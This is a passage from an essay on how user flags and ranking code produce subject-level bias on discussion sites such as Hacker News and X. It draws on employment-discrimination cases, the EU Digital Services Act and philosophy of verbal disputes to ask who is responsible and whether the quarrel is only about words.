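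If the site records only users' flags, the opposite can happen. Lowered posts get fewer readers, so perhaps users flag only 50 of the new 1,000. That makes 250 flagged posts out of 2,000, or 12.5 per cent, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. The site would stop lowering posts about harassment, although its users' opinions had not changed. The users and the learning method are the same in both cases, and the results differ because of what the programmers chose to count as a label.

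### Predicted reports on X

X already ranks posts partly by reports that nobody has made. In August 2026 the company updated its public ranking code, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. For each post that X might show a user, a model called Phoenix predicts how likely that user is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking the post or reporting it. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Social Media Today listed some of the weights:

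| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply | 5 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Mute | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the code, explains that the weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to counts of what users have done. Some people mistakenly divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would have almost no effect.

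Suppose Phoenix predicts that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 per cent chance of replying. Together these add 0.1 to the score. A one-in-10,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.02, so the score stays positive. A one-in-1,000 chance subtracts 0.23, which makes the score negative, and the code then ranks the post below every post whose score is not negative. A post can therefore disappear from someone's feed because the model predicts a tiny chance that this person would report it.

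The penalty applies only to that viewer, so a group that mass-reports a post doesn't directly lower its score in other people's feeds. The reports could still influence the model's later training or X's separate systems for removing posts. Predicting complaints also has some merit. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that predicted negative feedback already had a high weight, and welcomed this because users could teach the system what they didn't want to see.

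The published weights show how much a predicted report counts, but not which subjects the model predicts people will report. X's engineers could truthfully repeat dang's statement that none of the code considers social issues, even if Phoenix had learned that certain users tend to report posts about them. To check whether it had, one would have to run the model on pairs of posts that differ only in subject.

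### Reports and second opinions at Meta

In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. It would keep scanning automatically for serious ones, such as terrorism and fraud. It had also started using large language models to check some content a second time before enforcing its rules.

A second opinion may make human reviewers fairer. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People who judged alone tended to favour merchants, the more powerful party, in several ways. Most of these biases were weaker among people who also saw suggestions presented as an AI's, but one was stronger and a new one appeared. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, based on human moderators'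 judgements. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to good advice they believe comes from a machine, and did not test the quality of a machine's own advice.

Even a perfect reviewer can't remove rule-breaking posts that users don't report. Suppose 100 posts on each of two subjects break a rule, and users report 80 on the first subject and 40 on the second. The reviewer will remove 80 posts on the first subject and 40 on the second, and anyone checking its decisions would find no errors.

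## Who answers for bias that comes from users

When a site removes more posts on one subject only because users report more of them, the gap comes from the users, but they may not be the only ones who should answer for it.

Stinson treats the questions of where a bias arises and who is responsible for it as "orthogonal", meaning that the answer to one tells us little about the other. A data set can be biased even if the people who gathered it were careful, and a model can be biased even if its programmers meant well. Similarly, a fault in a site's code doesn't show that anyone was careless, and tracing a disparity to users doesn't clear the company of responsibility for acting on what they do.

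To judge responsibility, Stinson uses a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they don't know about a risk but should. Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 paper whose authors claimed they could detect criminality from photographs of faces. They apparently didn't foresee any harm, but they could easily have found out why similar nineteenth-century projects were bad science and morally objectionable. She finds the Toronto school boards harder to judge, because it isn't clear that they should have anticipated the effect of alphabetical order. Sometimes no individual is at fault. Collections of faces used in vision research contain too few Black women partly because of who gets to work in computer science, which no single researcher controls.

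By these definitions, the owners of the site with the five-flag rule would be at most negligent if they had never thought about audience size. If they had seen the removal rates and kept the rule, they would be reckless, unless the risk was reasonable to take. The Hacker News moderators knew about the pattern on their site in 2014, since dang wrote that heated social controversies reliably attract flags. Their responsibility therefore depended on whether they had a good enough reason to accept it.

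Stinson also warns that institutions use software to avoid blame. In 2020, Stanford Hospital left junior doctors who treated COVID-19 patients out of its first round of vaccinations, while senior staff who saw no patients were included. The hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm". A site that relies on flags can blame its users as well as its software.

### What operators decide and what they know

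Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags give websites a "powerful rhetorical legitimation". A site that removes or keeps a contentious post can claim to be carrying out its community's wishes. But the site doesn't have to honour the flags. In 2009, users heavily flagged a YouTube video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests. The video broke the site's rules on violence, but YouTube kept it because the company considered it newsworthy. YouTube also removed a British health service's video about teenage pregnancy after users flagged it, then restored it on learning who had made it.

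When an operator overrules some flags, leaving others in place is also a choice. Hacker News moderators, for example, turn off flags they consider unfair. They can't read every story, so they aren't necessarily at fault for a single bad flag they miss. They are more responsible for a lasting pattern, because they could change the rules that produce it.

Crawford and Gillespie suggest that companies benefit from keeping flags vague, since a vague complaint can justify almost any decision. This is an interpretation, because they don't have internal records showing that a company designed its flags for that purpose. They also offer a simpler explanation. YouTube said at the time that users uploaded more than 100 hours of video every minute, and a site of that size may have to rely on users to find bad material. Still, a company can let users find material without letting them decide what happens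 to it.

Operators also know more than flaggers do. Someone who flags a story sees only that story, while the operator can see whether thousands of similar flags fall mostly on one subject. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something on social media, most of them from marginalised groups. Platforms had told them so little that they had large gaps in their understanding of how their flags were evaluated. They flagged anyway, expecting online spaces to stay clean if everybody did the same. It would be unreasonable to blame such people for a pattern that only the operator can see.

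Some flaggers deserve more blame than others. Crawford and Gillespie describe Operation Smackdown, a campaign that bloggers launched in 2007 against YouTube videos they considered pro-Muslim. The bloggers told supporters how to flag the videos as promoting terrorism and announced a daily target on Twitter. They were responsible for trying to get the videos removed, but YouTube reviewed flagged videos and was no less responsible for its own decisions because of the campaign.

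### Communities that govern themselves

Members of a discussion site may reasonably decide what they want to discuss. The Hacker News regular who flagged diversity stories, fearing they would tear the site apart, was helping to run a place he valued. If moderators cancelled such flags whenever some subjects drew more of them than others, members would have a say only when the moderators agreed with them.

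The moderators would also have to take sides. Suppose they decided to halve the weight of flags on stories about diversity. They would first have to judge how many of those flags were unjustified, and the code would for the first time treat diversity differently from other subjects. Crawford and Gillespie make a similar point about larger platforms, where some users flag religious videos as hate speech and some religious users flag political videos as blasphemous. Whatever the platform does, it will favour one group's values over another's.

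But leaving the flags unadjusted also favours whoever flags most readily. Flaggers are usually a tiny fraction of the people who see a post. The others may approve of it, have no opinion, not know how to flag, or find it offensive but think it should stay up. If a site removes a story after 40 of its 10,000 readers flag it, the site has acted on the objections of 0.4 per cent of those readers without learning what the rest wanted.

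Some communities have better procedures for governing themselves. From 2011, a "Tribunal" in the online game League of Legends let experienced players judge reports of bad behaviour. Crawford and Gillespie note that players earned points for voting with the majority and could lose access if they often voted against it, which seems likely to reward conformity. Wikipedia's editors argue about changes on discussion pages that anyone can read, even years later. Wikipedia isn't very representative, since its administrators are disproportionately men and its quality controls can work against newcomers, but people can at least see how a decision was made and contest it.

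Hacker News is somewhere in between. Its members debate flagging in the comments and can ask moderators about particular stories, but they can't see who flagged a story or vote on the rules. The appeal to self-government would be more convincing if they could.

An operator can also accept procedural duties, such as checking for organised flagging and hearing appeals, without deciding how many stories a subject deserves. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to flag posts using one of 54 mock designs. People who saw the site's guidelines while flagging considered the process more transparent, and people who could type a comment felt they had more of a say. Participants also wanted to know whether reviewers were politically neutral, and wanted platforms to stop people from abusing flags. However, the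 flagging was simulated and the comment box had its effect even though no moderator would act on the comments, so a real site could get the same effect with a box that nobody reads.

### When customers supply the prejudice

Employers accused of discrimination have long blamed their customers in American courts. In 1967, Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant at Pan American World Airways, which turned him down because it hired only women for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, allows employers to hire by sex only if sex is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of the business.

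The trial court sided with Pan Am, finding that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women and accepting a psychiatrist's testimony that women were better at meeting passengers' psychological needs in an aircraft cabin. In *Celio Diaz, Jr. v. Pan American World Airways, Inc* (1971), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed, applying "a business necessity test, not a business convenience test". An airline's primary function is to transport people safely, and Pan Am already employed 283 men as stewards on some of its foreign flights.

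The court added that it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' preferences and prejudices decide whether discrimination was lawful, because Congress had passed the Act largely to overcome those prejudices. A company could take customers' preferences into account only if it could not otherwise perform its primary function.

The Pan Am case is a good answer to anyone who treats "the inputs users give it" as a complete excuse, since Pan Am was also giving its customers what they wanted. But the comparison with Hacker News is imperfect. Hacker News had no rule against stories on social issues comparable to Pan Am's explicit rule against hiring men as flight attendants. The appeals court treated a pleasant flight as incidental to an airline's business, but showing readers what they want to discuss is arguably a discussion site's primary function. Nobody has a right to a place on the front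 page comparable to an applicant's right to fair consideration for a job.

### A biased report and an unbiased decision

Pan Am's managers had adopted the discriminatory policy themselves. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a manager who wasn't prejudiced but relied on people who were. That manager's position is closer to that of a moderator who receives flags.

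Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and a member of the Army Reserve. Two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One of them, who had asked a colleague to help "get rid of him", gave him a disciplinary warning based on a rule that, according to Staub, didn't exist. The other later reported that he had violated the warning. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, had no hostility towards the Reserve. She relied on the report, reviewed Staub's file and fired him. When he complained that the first supervisor had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck didn't ask that supervisor about it.

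A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a law that protects members of the armed forces and is similar to Title VII. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the supervisors told her. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to harm the employee's position, and causes that harm directly enough. Buck's judgement was also a cause of the dismissal, but the court noted that injuries commonly have more than one cause. A court applying this rule therefore doesn't need to assign each cause a percentage of the result, which is impossible when causes interact, as flags and their weight do.

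The court also reasoned that if Buck's review had been enough to protect the hospital, any employer could escape liability by having an isolated official read files that biased supervisors had prepared.

An independent review protects the employer if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. The employer may still be liable if the reviewer considers the biased report without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that Staub should win his appeal but wanted a rule more lenient to employers. Alito thought an employer should not be liable if an official learns that a report may be biased, investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to doubt it.

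If the majority's rule were applied to flags, a moderator would break the link with the flaggers' bias by reading a flagged story and removing it because it clearly breaks the guidelines, whoever flagged it. The link would remain if the moderator treated the flags themselves as evidence that the story is bad.

Even a careful review of each report can miss bias in what gets reported. Suppose ten reservists and ten other employees have each done something that justifies dismissal, and a supervisor reports only the reservists. A reviewer could confirm every report and fire ten people for good reasons, but all ten would be reservists. The opinion doesn't discuss such a case. The same thing would happen on a website if users reported every violation on one subject and ignored violations on another.

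The analogy has other limits. The court emphasised that Staub's supervisors were the hospital's agents, with authority the hospital had given them. It contrasted them with a witness at a trial, and it expressly left open whether an employer would be liable if the biased report came from a co-worker. A website's users are not its employees, and someone who reports a post to a moderator is more like a witness than a supervisor.

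A user who flags a Hacker News story has more power than a witness, though, because the flag lowers the story before any moderator has looked at it. Alito argued that an official who merely rubber-stamps other people's recommendations has delegated the decision to them. Code that lowers a story in response to flags does nearly the same. By this reasoning, Hacker News has delegated more of its authority to flaggers than a site where flags only start a review, so it has more reason to answer for how they use it.

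*Staub* also requires hostility and an intention to cause harm. It would not help with the five-flag rule, where nobody disliked either subject.

### Uber's star ratings

Uber asks passengers to rate their driver from one to five stars after each ride, and it "deactivates" drivers whose average is too low. In 2015, it deactivated Thomas Liu, a driver in San Diego, after his average fell below 4.6. Liu is Asian, comes from Hawaii and speaks with a slight accent. He sued in 2020, arguing that by relying on ratings, Uber let passengers' racial prejudice determine who kept their jobs.

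Liu claimed disparate treatment, which requires an intention to discriminate, and disparate impact, which concerns practices that put a protected group at a significant disadvantage. Disparate impact is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him on both in *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), a decision that does not set a precedent.

To show intent, Liu pointed out that Uber knew passengers might discriminate, because it had cited that concern to defend its former ban on in-app tipping. The court answered that an employer's awareness of a policy's harmful effects is not intent to discriminate. Disparate treatment law is therefore narrower than Douglas's idea of recklessness, which covers anyone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk.

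In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the disparate-impact claim because Liu had not backed it up with facts about Uber. The court wrote that the problem was "not with Liu's theory" and that it was "hardly fanciful to suspect" that the ratings hurt minority drivers.

Liu's lawyers surveyed about 20,000 drivers who were their clients, and about a fifth replied. Among Black and Asian respondents, 24.1 and 24.6 per cent said that Uber had deactivated them because of their ratings, compared with 17.4 per cent of white respondents. But the lawyers asked drivers whether, if they had been deactivated, low ratings were the reason, which seemed to exclude everyone Uber had not deactivated.

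The district court showed why this mattered with a hypothetical group of 100 white and 100 Black drivers:

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Deactivated for low ratings | 5 | 5 |
| Deactivated for other reasons | 15 | 5 |
| Share of deactivated drivers who would answer "yes" | 25% | 50% |
| Share of all drivers deactivated for low ratings | 5% | 5% |

The survey would show a large racial gap even though the same share of each group had lost their jobs because of ratings. Many respondents had also evidently misunderstood the question. More than half of those who had answered "no" and replied to a follow-up said that Uber had never deactivated them.

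The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported Liu, arguing that his complaint was adequate (EEOC, 2023). After the appeals court rejected the complaint, the agency objected that the judges had demanded data on "actual conditions" too early in the case (EEOC, 2024). The court declined to rehear the case (Law360, *9th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc After Race Bias Ruling For Uber*, 2024). The EEOC's objection has some force, because Uber had records of its ratings and deactivations and Liu did not. Garrett had the same difficulty with Hacker News. Even so, Liu's survey could have shown a gap where none existed.

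The decision doesn't mean that a company may rely on biased ratings. Both courts examined Uber's use of the ratings as the possible discriminatory practice, though the appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that Liu had properly identified one. Neither court dismissed the case on the ground that passengers, not Uber, had given the ratings.

Title VII normally requires a plaintiff to show which particular practice caused a disparity. But if the plaintiff can demonstrate that the elements of an employer's decision-making process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Liu didn't need this exception because he had already named the use of ratings as a single practice.

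The exception could serve as a model for arguments about flags. A critic of Hacker News wouldn't have to say how much of a disparity came from the flags and how much from the weight the code gives them. A moderator's separate penalty could still be examined on its own. The critic would still have to prove that the process as a whole caused a disparity, which neither Liu nor Garrett managed to do. The exception also concerns an employer's own decision-making process, and a defendant could argue that outsiders' ratings or flags are not part of it.

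### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on these claims were unconstitutional. The office objected that the guidelines made employers liable for unequal effects alone and pressured them to take race into account. It read Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

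The opinion would also make such practices easier to defend. An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Uber could presumably meet that test by saying that ratings help it find bad drivers. The test is far weaker than the one in *Diaz*, which rejected mere convenience. However, *Diaz* concerned an open refusal to hire men rather than a neutral practice with unequal effects.

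Other agencies followed. In July, the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule for schools, which ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) called a decades-old standard. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had abandoned such cases, and Appel (2026) covered the change in August in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The EEOC, which had supported Liu two years earlier, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

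Withdrawing guidelines doesn't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring their own cases. They can also use state laws, as Liu did with California's. But a worker without an agency's help has to find the evidence alone, and Liu lost for lack of evidence.

The Justice Department's worry about employers also applies to websites. An operator who has to produce equal results for every subject might start weighting flags by subject, which would introduce the kind of rule that critics thought they had found in the code. That is a reason not to demand equal results, but unequal results still deserve attention because an operator can often respond by changing a rule that applies to every subject, such as the number of flags needed to remove a post.

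### Notices and risks under European law

None of these employment cases would help someone whose story sank on Hacker News. American law on users' posts mostly protects the site. As Crawford and Gillespie explain, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from many claims over what their users write, and from claims over material they remove in good faith because they find it objectionable. Copyright law protects sites that didn't know about an infringement. These laws encourage a site to wait for users to complain, but they don't require it to explain what it does with the complaints.

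Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, requires hosting services to let people submit notices about content they consider illegal. A notice should include the content's location and the reasons it is considered illegal, and the service must decide on it in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. The service is therefore answerable for its decision, even though a user prompted it. A Hacker News flag, by contrast, includes no reason and usually has nothing to do with illegality.

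Article 22 gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers". Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, explain that national regulators accredit these organisations for their expertise in a particular kind of illegal content. The organisations must be independent of platforms, report accurately and objectively, and publish annual reports. Regulators can suspend or revoke their status if their notices are poor. YouTube had a similar scheme in 2014, which let "super flaggers" report up to 20 videos at a time. One of them was a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police. YouTube chose its super flaggers itself, whereas under the European regulation, regulators choose trusted flaggers according to public conditions.

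Trusted flaggers can make notices more accurate, but they may also make platforms' attention to different kinds of illegal content less even. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven trusted flagger organisations, one of whom said that accreditation took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work. If only some groups can spare that much time, platforms will deal first with the kinds of illegal content those groups know about. Legal scholars have warned that governments could use the arrangement for "censorship-by-proxy" when public authorities become trusted flaggers. The platform still decides on each notice, so accreditation doesn't transfer the platform's responsibility to the flagger.

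Article 23 of the regulation requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, for a reasonable time and after first warning them. Small companies are exempt. Hacker News similarly takes away flagging rights, but for different behaviour. Under the policy dang described in December 2025, a user who flagged only political stories from one side would usually lose the right to flag. Article 23 would not cover someone who reported only one political side if all their reports were correct, because those notices would not be unfounded.

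Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the provision closest to the Hacker News dispute. It applies to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks from the design or functioning of their service, including its algorithms, and from how people use it. These include risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and civic discourse. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

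A very large platform therefore can't leave a risk out of its assessment just because its users cause it. If groups used mass reports to silence people, the platform would have to consider both the reports and the rules that make them effective. The regulation doesn't require equal results for every subject or oblige platforms to monitor everything users post. But because it covers expression and civic discourse as well as discrimination against people, it comes closer than employment law to addressing Garrett's complaint about subjects.

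Hacker News is almost certainly too small for Article 34 to apply, and a shortage of diversity stories on one technology site might not count as a systemic risk anyway. A site covered by Article 34 would at least have to examine its own records for risks of this kind, whereas Garrett had to guess from hourly snapshots.

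## Is the dispute only about words?

If the argument about Hacker News was "purely definitional", as dang feared, he and his critics agreed about how the site worked and differed only over what to call it. Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that when a dispute really is of this kind, the right thing to do is to declare it over. That would have suited dang better than Garrett, because it would have left the rankings as they were.

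The best-known example of a verbal dispute comes from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

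### Banning "algorithm"

The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, turned this idea into a test. The parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a part of their original disagreement that they can still state in their remaining vocabulary. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly about words. If they can't, it probably was, although Chalmers makes an exception for very basic words.

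For example, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether the defendant stabbed anyone. But if two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else once they stop using the word "planet".

One of dang's critics tried something similar by offering to replace "algorithm" with "system", but this failed because another user objected to the replacement. Chalmers's test is stricter because people have to describe what happens without using either word. The table applies this test to the main claims in the thread.

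| Claim without "algorithm" | dang | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from a few special cases, no code refers to social issues | Yes | Did not dispute it |
| Users often flag stories about heated social issues, and the code then lowers them | Yes | Yes |
| Stories about diversity can hardly stay visible | Did not say | Garrett said yes |
| The site should keep more of these stories visible | Open to ideas, but not at the price of more angry threads | Yes |

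The third claim is about the size of the effect. Another user disputed it, saying that diversity stories were often on the front page. The moderators could have settled this from their records by measuring how long such stories stayed there, compared with other stories that had as many votes, but a definition of "algorithm" wouldn't help settle it.

The fourth claim is about what the site should do. One critic told dang that if important stories were disappearing, "it's your duty to make sure that this doesn't happen", regardless of anyone's intent. dang invited suggestions for a better balance but thought it would be nihilistic to let the fights go on unchecked.

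So the two sides still disagreed about what the site should do, but it is less clear that this was part of their disagreement about the algorithm. As a rough check, Chalmers asks whether people who came to agree on the new sentence would also agree on the old one. Suppose dang became convinced that the site should keep more diversity stories visible. He could still say that the algorithm was unbiased and that users were burying the stories. By this check, the dispute over what the site should do was a separate one in the same thread.

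Chalmers also points out that whether a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing about it. dang made his remark about definitions to a commenter who had argued only that people flag stories on social issues and that the algorithm penalises what they flag. In edwintorok's thread, that commenter called the result "a nice case study in unintended consequences" and didn't say that anyone should change it. The two seem to have differed only over the word, so dang was probably right about that exchange. He would have been wrong to say the same to Garrett, who thought the site was hiding a serious problem in its readers' own industry.

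People can also seem to agree because they use a word differently. When a critic insisted that flags were part of the ranking algorithm, dang answered that of course they were. He probably meant the code that counts flags, while the critic may also have meant the people who flag. If so, they agreed on the sentence but not on its meaning, which would help explain why the argument continued.

Someone might still insist that what counts as an algorithm is a real question. For such cases, Chalmers suggests inventing two words. Let algorithm₁ be the code and algorithm₂ be the whole site, including its users. Both sides could then agree that algorithm₁ ignores social issues, apart from the special cases, and that algorithm₂ tends to push down the heated ones. They could still disagree about which of the two better fits what people mean by "algorithm". Studying how people talk could settle that,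 but we would learn nothing more about Hacker News.

The definition of "algorithm" might not give a clear answer. Ceruzzi, in *How Social Media's Giant Algorithm Shapes our Feeds*, complained to fellow historians of computing that newspapers made algorithms sound "sinister and menacing", when the textbook meaning is a finite set of well-defined steps. A colleague replied that the newspapers' usage was not inappropriate, because the term had evolved. A single writer can use both meanings. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) cites the communications scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos, who defined an algorithm as a series of steps but also wrote that algorithms can make mistakes and "operate with biases".

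### Banning "bias" as well

The same method works for "bias". Let bias₁ be a tendency to rank stories on a subject lower than their votes and age alone would, and let bias₂ be that tendency without a good reason. By dang's account, Hacker News had bias₁ against heated controversies. He and Garrett disagreed about whether it had bias₂, and they can discuss that without the term "bias₂" by saying what they think the reasons for the lower ranking are.

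Some of those reasons are predictions, for example about how many people would read the stories and whether the discussions would drive thoughtful users away. To test some of these predictions, moderators could cancel the flags on a random half of the flagged diversity stories for a few months, then compare how many people read each half and how the discussions went. It would be harder to measure who left the site because of the discussions.

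The two sides might still disagree even if they agreed on all the predictions. Suppose both accepted that keeping ten more of these stories up each month would inform 5,000 readers about harassment and drive away 50 good commenters. Garrett might think this worth it, and dang might not. They would then disagree only about what the site ought to do.

A follower of Kant and someone who judges acts only by their consequences may agree on every other fact about a lie and still disagree about whether it was right. If we ban "right", "ought", "should" and every similar word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they would still disagree, and that it would be a mistake to conclude that they merely use "right" differently. He makes an exception to his test for such disputes, which he calls "bedrock", because he thinks a few concepts are so basic that people can't explain a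 dispute about them in simpler terms.

This weakens the test, since we need another way to tell whether people lack the words to state their disagreement or have nothing left to disagree about. Chalmers suggests asking what depends on the answer. Nobody would do anything differently after learning whether the man went round the squirrel, but the Hacker News moderators have to decide whether to turn off the flags on the next story about harassment. That is a good reason to think their disagreement with Garrett was real.

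### Arguing over how to use a word

A dispute about a word can matter even when people agree on all the facts. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) gives the example of Oscar and Callie, who have both tasted the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. Both know what it tastes like, but cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so the label affects whether the chili gets more spice.

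Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each person uses the word in their own way and so recommends that usage to the other. They give the same account of a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. The speakers knew which races he had won. They disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover horses, probably because they disagreed about whether horses deserve that kind of praise.

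The choice of word matters more with "torture". The United Nations defines it as inflicting severe suffering for purposes such as punishment or getting information. The US Justice Department once reserved the word for pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Two people who follow different definitions could agree on exactly what waterboarding does to a prisoner and still disagree about whether it is torture. Someone who leaves out the word also suggests that waterboarding is acceptable, and that is worth arguing about.

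People usually take "bias" as a criticism, as they do "torture". dang accepted that the site was biased against bad discussions, which was a bias he could defend. He also agreed that the voting-ring detector caught some kinds of posts more often than others, but he rejected the label "biased" for it.

The idea fits "algorithm" less well. People negotiating over a word don't usually give it up, but Garrett switched to "ranking system" without comment, and another critic offered to drop "algorithm" altogether. They seem to have wanted dang to admit the result, whichever noun he used. The user who rejected the switch did care about the noun, because he wanted to keep a word for the code alone. dang was also relaxed about "penalise". When Garrett's own article sank, dang wrote, "Call that 'penalized' if you want", and insisted only that the article's content had nothing to do with it.

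Plunkett and Sundell also help explain why a critic called dang's first comment disingenuous. They note that people often communicate more than they literally say. On one common theory of number words, "one" means "at least one". A helium atom has two protons, so it is true on this theory that it has one, but anyone who hears this will think it has exactly one. Similarly, dang's statement that the algorithm did not penalise stories on social issues could be true of the code and still suggest that nothing on the site pushed them down. But the charge was unfair, because the same short comment went on to attribute the effects to flags and the ring detector.

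Both sides of the dispute have practical reasons to care about the word "bias", and what they stand to gain or lose depends partly on who might be blamed. Stinson observes that a reputation for discrimination harms the big technology companies and the whole field of machine learning, so researchers in the field have an interest in fixing the problem "or at least muting the conversation". People on the other side want to find the causes of discrimination so they can prevent it and compensate the people it has harmed.

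Bridewell and colleagues suspect that arguments about whether an algorithm is biased become heated because the word "bias" makes a program sound like a person. In their view, someone who is biased in the blameworthy sense can consider alternatives, judge them against their values, choose on that basis and act on the choice. The programs that people accuse of bias can't do all of this, so the accusation irritates technically minded listeners. They think people also get angry about handing moral decisions to a machine without a conscience, and about having nobody to appeal to when it decides against them. Bridewell and colleagues didn't test this conjecture.

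They propose keeping "bias" as a technical term for both people and programs, and using "prejudice" for the faults that only a person can have. That might have calmed the quarrel between LeCun and Gebru, but it would have done little to settle the dispute on Hacker News, where dang's main critics hadn't accused the code of prejudice. dang could have admitted to a technical bias without weakening his position, and Garrett would have needed another word for his complaint, such as "unfair", which they would then have argued about.

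### What each usage can hide

The choice of words can also affect where people look for a problem, and whether they look at all. Someone who uses "algorithm" narrowly may check the code, find nothing wrong and stop. *This Thing Called Fairness* notes that technologists often place unfairness in the data or in how society uses a tool, which lets them keep treating the tool as neutral. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* warns that existing legal definitions let automated decision systems escape scrutiny, which may make it harder for the people they harm to get redress.

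In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) describes what a narrow check missed in hiring. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants now routinely have it audited for bias. But as far as Narayanan knows, they have never let independent auditors check whether it predicts who will do the job well. When investigators tested one program that rates people from videos, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a program could pass a bias audit if its mistakes were equally common in every group.

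An audit of one program also can't show which job applicants have to go through it. Narayanan writes that employers mostly use these tools to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them. Any harm therefore falls mainly on people with lower incomes, even if the program treats all its applicants alike.

Narayanan makes a similar point about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It became notorious when the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan wonders whether using it would have been just if reporters had found no gap, since courts would still be locking people up for crimes they had not committed. That is an objection to the detention itself,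 and changing the software's error rates would not answer it.

The broad usage, however, can make it harder to see which part needs repair. Although Narayanan thinks the narrow approach has achieved little overall, he lists a few cases in which blaming a particular algorithm led to a remedy. Amazon scrapped a program for screening résumés after finding that it was biased by gender. The British police changed a risk assessment tool because of concerns that it picked out too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Each case involved a specific tool that could be withdrawn or changed, although Narayanan doubts that the companies and governments involved would have acted without public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits.

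Stanford's vaccine list shows how a vague use of "the algorithm" can make a result harder to understand. According to PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, the algorithm was a formula based on written rules, which took account of employees' ages and jobs and of public health guidance. Only seven of the hospital's 1,300 medical residents made the list. Staff who saw the formula could have worked out which rules had put the residents so low, but calling it "the algorithm" may have made it sound too complicated to question.

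Neither use of "biased" helps much in finding a cause. Imagine two discussion sites that each sink 60 of every 100 stories about discrimination and 40 of every 100 about programming. On the first site, users flag both subjects equally, and a rule against overheated discussions sinks the extra 20. On the second, that rule rarely takes effect, and the extra 20 sink because of flags. A defender's claim that no rule mentions discrimination and a critic's claim that the system is biased would each be as true of one site as of the other. But giving flags less weight would narrow the gap only on the second site, so anyone trying to fix the problem has to identify which part of the system causes it.

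Kristian Lum and Rumman Chowdhury, researchers who study the social effects of AI, suggest that people who want to hold algorithms to account can avoid the argument about labels by paying less attention to a system's design and more to its impact. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, partly reproduced in beSpacific's *What is an “algorithm”?*, they point out that the same algorithm can do good in one context and have a very different effect in another, depending on the data and on how people use the results.

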